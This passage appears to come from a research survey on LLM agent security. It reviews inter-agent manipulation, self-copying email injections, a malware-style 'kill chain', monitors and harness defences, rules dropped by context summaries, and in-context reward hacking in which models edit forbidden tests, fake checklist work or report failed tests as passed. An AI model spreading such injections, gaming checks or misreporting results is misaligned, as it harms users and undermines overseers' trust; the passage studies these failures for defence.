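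Success depends on which agent the attacker controls, because each tool belongs to a particular agent. For example, only one agent can send messages and only one can change files. A corrupted agent that already has the right tool can use it directly, so the researchers left those cases out. In all the others, it has to persuade another agent, often through a manager agent. In one published transcript, a corrupted code reviewer suggests adding an outside library that a simple game doesn't need. The manager passes the suggestion to the programmer, who adopts it. At the next review, the reviewer proposes a different library, and the programmer adopts that too.

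The researchers also tried two fixed injections, one in the user's instruction and one in a tool's output. The table shows how often the team of agents carried out the harmful action.

| Model | Corrupted agent | User's instruction | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Llama-70b | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| Mistral | 59% | 58% | 38% |
| Command-R | 49% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 71% | 60% | 59% |
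| Qwen3 | 40% | 41% | 38% |

Nöther and colleagues take this as evidence that agents manipulate each other much more effectively than fixed text does. However, the comparison favours the corrupted agent, because its results count an action as achieved if the attack worked from any position in the team. This gave it several chances, while each injection had only one. Despite this advantage, the three routes worked about equally well with Qwen3.

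They also report that more capable models are often more vulnerable. This is hard to interpret because the corrupted agent ran on the same model as its victims, and a more capable model is probably also better at manipulation. The fixed injections avoid this problem, and Llama-70b still did worse against them than Llama-8b, so at least part of the weakness is in the victim. However, Qwen3 resisted much better than the older Qwen2.5.

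Communication structure may also matter, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect because the five teams had different tasks and tools. The researchers suggest that teams with a central manager are safer than layered ones, citing the personal assistant environment. But the software company also had a central manager, and with most models its corrupted agents succeeded about as often as those at the layered newspaper.

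Adding an agent that read all messages and stopped the run when it suspected manipulation reduced successful attacks by 55% with Llama-70b but by only 27% with GPT-4.1. It did not noticeably lower the quality of the teams' ordinary work.

### Text that copies itself

An injection can also spread from one assistant to another. In the Morris-II experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an email assistant stores incoming messages and retrieves some of them when it drafts a reply. A poisoned message contains instructions to copy the message into the reply and to do something harmful, such as adding private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant then stores the reply, and the process can start again.

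*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a test of this with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised another assistant. The recipient did not have to open an attachment or follow a link, but the assistant had to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. The experiment took place in a controlled setting and is not evidence of a worm in public email.

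One in five is enough for an outbreak only if compromised assistants send enough messages. Suppose each sends m messages to people not yet affected before somebody cleans it up, and a share v of those people use a vulnerable assistant. Each compromised assistant then produces on average

0.2vm

new ones, and the outbreak grows only while this is above 1. If everybody used the same vulnerable assistant, more than five messages would be enough. If one person in ten did, it would take more than 50. The share of people with similar assistants therefore matters as much as the wording of the prompt.

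*AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations, and argues that earlier attacks of this kind die out once the assistant stops retrieving the poisoned message. *Compositional Threat Analysis* says Morris-II persists in the assistant's memory. The two accounts are compatible, since a message can stay in memory for months without having any effect until the assistant retrieves it. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), injections can also pass directly between agents in a team, which Lee and Tiwari call "prompt infection". Agents can also pass on strategies without an attacker.

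### Promptware and malware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) calls prompts designed to behave like malware "promptware" and divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets text in front of the model (initial access), overcomes its safety training (privilege escalation) and learns what the agent can reach (reconnaissance). The text may then be saved in memory (persistence), fetch new instructions (command and control) and spread to other systems or users (lateral movement) before it does what the attacker wanted (actions on objective). The paper offers the stages as an aid to thinking and doesn't claim that every attack fits them, and the coffee break attack, for example, needed only the first and last stages.

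This is useful to defenders because an attack that gets past one stage can still fail at another. A harness that does not save instructions from outside documents prevents the memory contamination described above, though not the injection itself. Morris-II would stop spreading if people had to approve each email before their assistants sent it and they noticed the copied text.

The malware comparison fits the injected text less well. WannaCry's code did the same thing on every vulnerable machine, whereas an injection works only if the model follows it, which may vary between models or after an update. *The Promptware Kill Chain* calls promptware polymorphic, but polymorphic code keeps its function when its appearance changes. A reworded prompt may stop working, so attackers need feedback. A patch fixed the vulnerability that WannaCry exploited, but no equivalent exists for prompt injection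 because the weakness lies in how models process text. In the PIPETTE tests, training made the attacks less frequent but did not eliminate them.

Hu and colleagues argue that malicious tools differ from traditional malware, which breaks in through a flaw, because an agent chooses to run them. That overstates the novelty, since people have long installed harmful programs presented as useful. But a model now makes part of the choice, and an attacker can test wording on a model more easily than on people.

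Self-copying prompts also adapt less than Guan and colleagues' worm. The prompt in Morris-II carries the same instructions from one mailbox to the next, so in that sense it is as static as WannaCry.

### Defences that learn from failed runs

Defenders can use feedback as well. PIPETTE does so once, before release, to change the model's weights. HARD, a system by Ruan and colleagues, instead revises the harness. It attacks an agent and collects the runs in which the agent did something harmful or failed to complete its task. One model identifies which part of the defence was responsible, such as the part that controls what the agent reads or which actions it may carry out. Another model rewrites that part with as few changes as possible, and the cycle repeats.

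After this process, direct injections by a malicious user succeeded in 15.4% of cases, injections in outside material in 1.0%, contaminated memories in 6.7% and harmful add-on skills in 10.2%. The rates for three handwritten defences ranged from 13% to 66%. The agent also completed more of its tasks under attack, with the completion rate rising from 52% to 92% in the tests with harmful skills. Three models did the rewriting in separate trials with contaminated memories, and attacks succeeded less often with each model's final version than with the handwritten defence.

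HARD's test cases were new, but they came from the same benchmark as the attacks it was trained on. The results therefore show that it copes with new examples of familiar attacks, but they don't show whether it would cope with an unfamiliar kind. He et al. used a harder test, training on one benchmark and evaluating on two others. However, they ran only one round of attack and training, which they note cannot find weaknesses that first appear in the hardened agent.

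If a defence keeps learning, the model that rewrites it has to read the attackers' text, and an attacker could address an injection to that model. When He and colleagues had a model describe the injections they had collected, they faced a similar risk and told the model never to follow any instructions in them. The threat model of Ruan and colleagues does not cover this attack, because it assumes that the attacker cannot change the harness.

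Ruan and colleagues report that HARD held up better than the handwritten defences against malicious users who typed to the agent directly and revised their requests in response to its replies. For injections hidden in documents, however, HARD's 1.0% comes only from fixed attacks, the same kind of test on which SecOPD scored 0.52%.

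## Requirements lost over repeated steps

An agent can also become unsafe when nobody is attacking it. It may deliver the faster code or finished report a user asked for, but drop a requirement that nobody repeated, such as a check on user input or a rule against emailing outsiders. An attack agent that fails usually gets an error message and can try something else, but a dropped requirement often produces no message, so nothing prompts the agent to restore it.

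### One database function over ten rounds

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of C and Java code in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o revise the code in 40 chains of ten rounds each, which produced 400 revised samples. Each chain used one kind of request throughout, for better performance, new features, better security or simply better code. In each round the model received the request and the previous version of the code.

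One of the functions handled database access. It began with parameterised queries, which send the user's input separately from the command, so the database never treats the input as an instruction. The requests asked GPT-4o only to improve the code. In the second round, GPT-4o simplified the queries and removed the parameters. In the fourth, it built queries by joining pieces of text, so a user could type part of a command into a form and the database might run it. In the sixth, it added stored results without checking input enough, and in the eighth it added support for transactions, with timing-dependent errors. By the tenth, a general-purpose layer around the database had several vulnerabilities like the one from round four.

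Each change made the code simpler, more flexible or more capable, so each reasonably answered the request. But the protection existed only in the original code, the request didn't mention it, and nothing in the loop tested for it. In another chain, the request conflicted directly with a protection. When asked to make a memory function faster, GPT-4o removed the bounds check in the first round. That check stops a program from writing outside its own memory.

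The study's best-known result is that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The abstract gives this figure without the counts behind it. The baseline is presumably the first round, because the original code had no known vulnerabilities. The study also reports the average number of vulnerabilities per sample, which was 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three.

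Shukla and colleagues also report 387 distinct vulnerabilities. A flaw that lasts six rounds counts once in this total but raises the average in each of those rounds. The total comes to about 9.7 flaws per chain. If about 6.2 were present at the end, GPT-4o must have removed some flaws while adding others.

The study tested ten functions and one model from 2024, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. Its main regression also treats the 400 samples as independent, although 40 come from each function. Nobody corrected the code between rounds. The researchers reviewed every version only to count its flaws, and they describe the design as a worst case. They did not compare the model with human programmers, who would also introduce some flaws if they had to add a feature ten times in a row. The code also grew more complex, and flaws rose by about 14% for every 10% increase in complexity,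 so additional code probably explains part of the increase in flaws but not all of it.

Requests for better security produced a net improvement in 27% of rounds, mostly among the first three. These improvements came from adding input checks and fixing obvious memory errors. Later rounds often added layers of encryption or validation that did not fit together properly. The researchers recommend at most three rounds before a person reviews the code.

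### What a scanner misses

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs, each with its own tests. GPT-4o revised each program in four ten-round chains, one for each kind of request. In 43.7% of the 96 chains, a standard code scanner found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. The table compares the two studies by kind of request.

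| Request | Distinct vulnerabilities, Shukla and colleagues | Critical ones among them | Chains with more vulnerabilities after ten rounds, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 | 52.8% |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 | 38.2% |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 | 44.5% |
| Better security | 38 | 7 | 28.6% |

New features caused the most damage in both studies, and security requests caused the least. The percentages in the last column are approximate, because no whole number of chains out of 24 gives 52.8%.

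The same paper comes closest to replicating the result on newer models. With GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, respectively, 10.5%, 6.2% and 4.2% of chains ended with more critical or high-severity vulnerabilities than they started with. These rates are not comparable with the 43.7%, which covers vulnerabilities of every severity. The average number of serious vulnerabilities per program barely changed, by +0.13, −0.01 and −0.13, so the newer models removed about as many as they introduced. The paper concludes that the problem is prevalent across models, but these results are weak evidence of a general decline in security, at least as measured by flaws that a scanner can detect. None of the three is among the strongest models of 2026.

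A scanner looks for known patterns of insecure code, so it can easily miss the removal of a safeguard. When a user asked for simpler code, a model deleted the function that validated user input. The scanner raised no warning because the queries still used parameters, but the code had lost a layer of protection. When a user asked for an administrator shortcut, the model wrote a path that skipped the permission checks. Chen and colleagues call this "latent security degradation". They measured it by having Claude Opus 4.5 review the code before and after the ten rounds, but they did not compare its judgements with human reviewers'.

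One remedy is to scan every new version and reject any that raises new warnings. With GPT-5-Nano, this prevented every decline the scanner could detect, but the share of chains with a hidden decline rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. The researchers suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted bolder changes. But if each method ran on 96 chains, this is a rise from 12 chains to 20, which could be chance. The scanner also may not be the cause, because a gate that used only functional tests did just as badly, at 22.9%.

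In the paper's own remedy, one agent lists the program's protections before each round, such as validation functions and permission checks, and another writes the new version. The harness accepts this version only if it passes the tests, raises no new scanner warnings, stays within a limit on the size of the change and retains the essential protections from the list. Otherwise, the model gets a description of what failed and tries again. After several failures, the harness keeps the old version.

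With this system, the share of chains with a hidden decline fell to 2.1%. The paper also reports that scanner warnings never increased from one version to the next:

V(Pᵢ₊₁) ≤ V(Pᵢ),

where V(Pᵢ) is the number of warnings for version i. This is true by design, because the harness discards any version that breaks the rule, so the 2.1% is the more informative result. The protection had a price. In a separate comparison, the system completed 77% of the requested tasks, against 100% with no protection.

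The remedy works because deleting a check now produces a failure message, which the model can respond to as it would to a crash. However, it covers only the protections that the first agent recognises, and a simple search for a function's name would not show that the program no longer calls that function.

### Safe steps in an unsafe sequence

The deleted check was at least visible in the code. In a longer workflow, every action may be acceptable and only the combination wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this safety drift. In their notation,

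safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every step t,

yet the trajectory as a whole breaks a safety rule. In their shortest example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to somebody outside the organisation.

Whether a run counts as safety drift depends partly on how much context the monitor receives. A monitor given the whole history could flag the email as a leak when the agent tried to send it, so that last step would no longer count as safe. In the experiment, though, more context did not help much. When a model judging each step was also given the last three actions, it caught 57.9% of violations instead of 52.6%, but its false alarms rose from 38.2% to 47.1% of safe runs.

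The researchers' own monitor is meant to predict violations. It assigns the run one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the data and tools the agent has used. From 285 training runs, they estimated how often a run moves from each level to the others. A run at the second level, "mild", had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step and a 46% chance within five steps. For communication tasks, the chance within five steps was 85%. In the tests, the monitor's warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

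The monitor receives the task type as well as the agent's actions, and the task type alone explains nearly all of the monitor's high detection rate. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs counted as violations, compared with 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. A monitor that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The real monitor did no better, with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 12%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that watching the sequence of actions helps to predict a violation.

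Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows from their model's assumptions that an agent's exposure to data and tools never falls and that the run never ends. They acknowledge that real agents complete their tasks and stop, and 171 runs in their data finished without a violation.

### How errors add up

The arithmetic of PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewrites also applies to lost requirements. If an agent has a small chance e of losing one at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it loses nothing in n steps is

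(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 1% and n = 100, the chance of losing nothing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would lose something in nearly two runs out of three. In the simulated intrusion with 32 steps, the agent could tell when an attack had failed, so it made up for a high failure rate by trying again, but an agent that doesn't know it has lost a requirement has no reason to do so.

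*Less Is More* (2026) applies this arithmetic to a test on questions about program code, in which an agent that chose its own tools got 25.0% right and a simpler method got 58.3%. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and the paper calculates that even 90% accuracy at each step would give only about 59% success overall. It describes this as consistent with the gap but notes that the experiment did not isolate compounding as the cause. Some failures were also not random errors, because the agent kept calling tools to gather background information and never addressed the question.

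Accuracy falls as tasks get longer. *LEAD* (2026) reports that it falls rapidly on long puzzles even when each step is simple. But the steps are probably not independent, because an early mistake changes the situation in which the agent makes its later decisions, as the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) explains. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a manual check for this pattern in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. It estimates that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled errors caused by earlier errors, but notes that deciding which steps were correct is a matter of judgement.

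It may seem that if errors cause more errors, the true figure must be worse than 37%. But the formula gives the chance of a run with no errors, which depends only on how often a first error occurs. If most errors come in clusters, the same average error rate leaves more runs untouched. Suppose agents never make errors on half of the tasks and make them in 2% of steps on the other half. The average is still 1%, but the share of clean runs is

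(1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰) / 2,

or about 57%. The runs that do go wrong contain more errors.

Agents can also repair a mistake before it matters, as the agent in the shop example did when its script crashed. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs. The 37% is a useful reference point, but it isn't a forecast for any particular agent.

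### Drift measured, simulated and proposed

Researchers use "drift" for several different failures, and the evidence for them is uneven. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a small test of real agents, in which seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had tools for reading and writing files and running Python. In one of the four tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six models objected in words, but four of them then used their tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times and then tried to run code that would remove the record.

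Yu and colleagues attribute this to how the loop works. A refusal is only text in the agent's context, and the harness keeps prompting for the next action. This explanation is plausible and fits the other cases in which nothing enforced a requirement. The scoring may somewhat overstate the problem, because any tool use on this task counted as a failure. A model that refused and then only read the file would have scored the same as one that tried to delete the record.

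The "operational hallucination" in the title means repeating the same action without making progress. One agent, asked for an average profit, calculated it correctly and then kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns. Of the seven models, only Llama-3.1 met the researchers' criterion for such repetition on the harmless task. Each model attempted each task once under the reported conditions, so the study shows that such failures happen but not how often. The researchers also say that their main measure, which compares words with actions over a whole run, does not track drift over time.

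*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal. In its example, an agent has to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. The first search identifies her, but the agent makes three more searches about the same film. The only harm is wasted effort. A second model, trained to watch the agent and intervene, raised scores on seven question-answering benchmarks by an average of 6.7 points with less than one intervention per task, so at least some of the agents' lost points had been due to detours that a reminder could correct.

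A *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift followed agents through more than 100,000 tokens of context. All of them drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and something in the environment pushed against their goal. Further tests suggested that agents increasingly copied patterns from their own earlier behaviour as the context grew. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents mostly resisted such pressure in a stock-trading simulation where their goal was to maximise profit. But when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Newer models may therefore be better at keeping to a goal than at noticing that they have drifted from it. Both studies applied pressure deliberately, so they do not show how often agents drift in ordinary work.

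*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports the most dramatic decline, based entirely on 847 simulated workflows. Over long interactions, the success rate of the simulated agent teams fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, and people had to intervene three times as often. The correct answers also came from the simulation's settings, so these figures are projections from assumptions about how agents behave and do not show that any real team declined this way. Regularly summarizing the agents' history cut drift by about half in the simulation, but experiments with real agents show that summaries can also cause requirements to be lost.

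Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose the term "constraint drift" for safety rules that lose their force during a run. Theirs is a position paper, and it identifies five ways this can happen:

- A summary or stored memory omits or blurs the rule.
- Permission grows as agents pass a task on, so that permission to read becomes permission to edit.
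- Private data leaks through internal messages or requests to tools.
- The log doesn't record why an action was allowed.
- An agent weakens a rule because this makes the task easier to complete, for example by deleting a test that fails.

Li and colleagues propose that the harness store each rule as a signed record and check it before every critical action, so that the rule doesn't depend on the model's memory. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* applies a similar idea to code with its list of protections. Li and colleagues' five categories help an investigator decide where to look, but their paper only illustrates them with coding examples and doesn't show how often each one occurs. In one example, a rule against deleting files outside the login module becomes "clean up irrelevant files" when the agent's memory is condensed. Other researchers have tested this kind of loss directly.

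### Rules that a summary leaves out

A long run produces more text than a model can read at once. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual solution, compaction. The harness pauses the agent, has a model summarise the run so far, replaces the old context with the summary and lets the agent continue. Many systems do this well before the context is full, because models become less accurate as the context grows.

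*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what these summaries leave out. In one test, an agent had to rebuild a command-line program from a copy that it could run but not read. The first message contained three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and after ten summaries about two were missing.

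This pattern is another reason to distrust the assumption of independence. If each summary had a one-in-three chance of dropping each remaining rule, a rule's chance of surviving ten summaries would be (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. About a third of the rules actually survived. Once a rule is in the first summary, later summaries seem likely to repeat it. The comparison is rough, because runs long enough to need ten summaries may differ from shorter ones.

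The agents' scores showed little sign of the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness summarised their work often or rarely. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can check its earlier work by reopening the files on disk, whereas a rule from the first message exists only in the context. However, on one benchmark, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when the harness summarised most often and about 0.60 when it did so less often.

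The same work also covered real sessions between users and coding agents, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The summaries are written to help the agent finish its task, so they naturally describe the task more than the limits on it. The experiment with the three rules was small, with two programs and two runs per configuration, and a language model judged which rules were missing.

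A missing rule does not always lead to a violation. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what agents do once a rule is missing. In one scenario, an assistant has a standing rule never to send email outside the company. When a user asks it to forward a draft contract to an external lawyer, it refuses. It then works on other things until the harness summarises the session. The summary describes the work accurately but leaves out the rule. When the user asks again, the assistant sends the contract.

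The experiment used nine rules and seven models, with 189 runs in each condition. Agents never broke a rule that was still in their context. They broke it in 30% of runs after a single summary, and in 47% when they had never been told the rule. Chen also had three other models judge whether the rule had survived in 81 of the summarised runs. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not. An agent that loses a rule therefore behaves much like one that never had it. Chen claims that, for some models, summarising a rule can be worse than never stating it. In the clearest example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 16 of 27 runs after a summary and in 10 of 27 without any rule, but this difference is too small to establish the claim.

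Chen also tested whether the violations came from losing the rule or from the length of the run. GLM-5.1 committed no violations in a long context that still contained the rule. It committed them in 60% of runs when given a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The long context had only 5,900 tokens, so length may still cause problems in much longer runs. The violation rate also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading DeepSeek's.

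Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for arbitrary company rules such as writing all emails in English. They rose by only 6 points for general norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models mostly follow general norms anyway, but an agent cannot work out a company's own rules for itself.

The 30% figure probably overstates the risk for longer summaries, because the experiment set a tight word limit. In a separate test with a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and agents committed violations in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% of the rules survived and agents committed violations in 28% of runs. Developers who shorten summaries to save money therefore increase the risk of violations.

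In these tests, violations fell to zero when the harness kept the rule outside the summary and reinserted it afterwards, which added about 47 tokens. Rules also kept their full effect when they were in the system message, which holds standing instructions and which many harnesses exclude from summarization. Both methods require somebody to identify the rule in advance. A company can do this for its email policy, but it is harder when a user tells the agent halfway through a session to leave the login page alone for now. Salle and colleagues found that summaries often lose instructions of this kind.

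## Models that exploit the feedback they are given

In the code-revision experiments, security declined because nothing in the loop measured it. A loop can also fail when an agent keeps revising its work to raise a score, because the score may keep rising after the work has stopped improving or started to get worse. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens within a run and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

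### A rising score and a falling result

Suppose a company uses one model to draft a printer setup guide and a second model to score each draft from 1 to 10. The score is a proxy for what the company wants, a guide that people can follow. Later, customers try all the drafts and rate them on the same scale. The numbers below are invented.

| Round | Proxy score | True quality | True quality minus proxy score |
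|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | −5 |

The second draft adds a missing step, so both numbers rise. Later drafts add headings and reassuring phrases, which raise the scoring model's score but make the guide harder to follow. A program that kept the highest-scoring draft would keep the fifth, which is worse than the first.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference in the last column as

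Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where x is the task, y the output, r\* the quality people want and r̃ the measured reward. A gap alone is not reward hacking, since a harsh scorer would leave a constant gap. The sign of hacking is that the measured reward rises while the true one stalls or falls. The survey attributes this to compression, because any evaluator reduces many qualities to a single number and so gives very different outputs the same score. For example, a program that solves a problem and a program that merely lists the answers to the tests will both pass.

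### Tweets, bank transfers and essays

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways a feedback loop can cause harm. In output refinement, the agent revises a text. When an agent revised its earlier tweets to maximise engagement, the new tweets were more engaging but also more toxic. In policy refinement, the agent changes its course of action. An agent that has to pay a bill may learn from an error message that the account has too little money, then transfer money from another account without asking. The agent in the shop example also worked around an error, but it stayed within what the user had authorised.

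In the tweet experiment, toxicity was a side effect that the score was never meant to measure. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by a different group (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a loop can also damage the quality that the score is supposed to measure. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised each of 23 personal essays from college applications five times. The same model also judged the essays, scoring each version against a written rubric and suggesting changes. Each version was then rated by three people using the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

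With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the human raters agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation. The researchers suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model. But a copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time, without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the shared conversation seems to matter more than the shared model. The gap also lost statistical significance when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, although 23 essays per setting are too few to rule out a small effect.

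McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied a more deliberate kind of cheating. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to show research work it had not done. After a low reward, the model had to reflect on how to do better, then try again with its earlier attempts still in the context. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with reflection. For other models, the rate was as high as 97%.

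More attempts alone would not explain the 2%. After no successes in 10,000 attempts, the true rate is probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would produce an edited checklist at most

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰ ≈ 0.3%

of the time. The model must have used what it learned from the earlier attempts. A safety test that gives a model one attempt can therefore miss behaviour that appears in a loop.

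The task made cheating more likely than most real work would, because no honest attempt could earn the reward. In some runs, the model's reasoning was also less deceptive than the result suggests, since the model tried to finish the work even though the prompt had said it was too late. No model took the most extreme option in these tests, which was to edit its own reward function.

### Giving in to a wrong test

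Coding agents usually rely on tests that somebody else wrote. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a method for training coding models, but the paper also examines what happens when a few tests are wrong. In an experiment with 184 programming problems, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two tests. For example, if a program should double a number, its tests might expect 4 for the input 2 and 10 for the input 5. After the swap, they expect 10 for 2 and 4 for 5.

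The model received one failed test after each attempt. It could revise its program up to eight times but could not edit the tests. A separate set of correct tests, which the model never saw, measured whether the program still worked.

All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse after the feedback than on their first attempt. For most of them, the largest drop came at the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse after that, although it improved steadily when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy a wrong test, then change it back when the next failed test was correct. As a result, it made more errors than Claude (879 versus 698), but on fewer problems (30 versus 57).

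GPT-5 also sorted the errors into categories, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, the largest category was "semantic drifting", which made up 40–70% of errors. In these cases, the model concluded that it had misread the problem and wrote a program for a different problem. Most models wrote the expected answer directly into the program much less often.

Whether semantic drifting counts as reward hacking is debatable. It resembles reward hacking in that the visible result improves while the true one gets worse, as in the printer example. But people who supply a test normally intend it to be followed, so a model that reinterprets the problem to fit the test may be making a mistake. The distinction affects the remedy, because a model that mistakenly relies on bad feedback needs to learn when to question it, whereas one that cheats deliberately has already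 detected that the tests conflict with the task.

### Tampering with an impossible test

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes most of this ambiguity. Its tests contradict the task description, so no program that follows the description can pass them, and any pass is evidence of cheating. In some versions, the model can edit the test files, although its instructions forbid this. The right response is to report the contradiction and accept failure. The paper reports that frontier models frequently cheated and that stronger models generally cheated more.

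The COBALT experiment, in contrast, measured whether a model could keep a correct program despite bad feedback, and the model could not change the tests. In both experiments, a model fails if it writes the expected answers into its program.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an online essay, argues that recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then deliberately take misaligned actions. The results of *ImpossibleBench* fit this claim better than those of *COBALT*, where many of the errors look like misplaced trust.

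The effect of capability also differs between experiments. GPT-4's scores were less inflated than GPT-3.5's in the essay study, but stronger models cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* and edited the checklist more often in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 also judged the essays, so the evaluator improved along with the author, whereas a test suite or reward rule does not become harder to exploit when the model improves.

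### Signals of a run going badly

How well a run is going may affect when a model cheats. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, models received a low reward before each new attempt. In one run on difficult programming problems, the open model GPT-OSS-20B considered cheating in its written reasoning after 23 failures. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of accumulating failure in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

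The researchers had three open models write 1,774 short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data. Some of the tasks went well and others badly. None of the stories involved cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotional words and direct statements about how the task was going. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for the two groups of stories and called the resulting direction "task badness". To check it, they gave the models a sentence about a fix that had failed N times in a test lasting M seconds. Activation along this direction rose with N, up to about ten failures, but not with M.

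They then compared 48 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B edited the forbidden tests in *ImpossibleBench* with 48 in which it did not. Over the ten turns before the first edit, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the total size of the activations, while in the runs without edits it rose by 0.2%. After the cheating, the signal fell to nearly its level in runs on solvable tasks.

The signal is only moderately useful as a warning. In a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run shows the larger rise about 77% of the time. An alarm set at a fixed level would work poorly, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

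The researchers also changed the activations directly. On one task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without intervention. The table shows the results of subtracting the direction in different amounts, given as a share of the size of the activations.

| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies noting the contradiction after a failed attempt, in runs without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 99% |
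| 37.5% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |

With the 25% dose, the model identified the tests as impossible and kept submitting honest fixes. With the 50% dose, it repeatedly reported in 13 of 20 runs that a test had passed, even directly after the software had returned a failure. The cheating rate is therefore also a proxy, and a developer who minimised it would choose a setting that makes the agent unreliable.

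Adding the direction had the opposite effect, raising the cheating rate on a second task from 41% to 87%. But the effect was only partly specific to task badness. At the 25% dose, subtracting a direction for desperation lowered the rate on the first task from 97% to 64%, and subtracting one for nostalgia lowered it to 83%. A random direction made no difference.

The other two models gave less consistent results. Subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 42% to 20% in Gemma-4-31B and from 18.7% to 4.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. But in GPT-OSS the signal was just as high in runs that failed without cheating, so it could not identify the runs that would end in cheating. Subtracting the direction also had no effect on Gemma in a business task where the instructions left it unclear whether opening a competitor's file was allowed.

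The claim in the paper's subtitle that these activations "drive" reward hacking is stronger than the evidence. In the interventions, large changes along this direction altered how often a model cheated. But the changes that had an effect in Qwen were about ten times the natural rise, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues acknowledge that natural variation probably explains only part of the cheating. They suggest that failures such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents should be most likely late in long, unsuccessful runs. Their experiments on three smaller models make this plausible but do not test it for that incident.

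### One model, three time horizons

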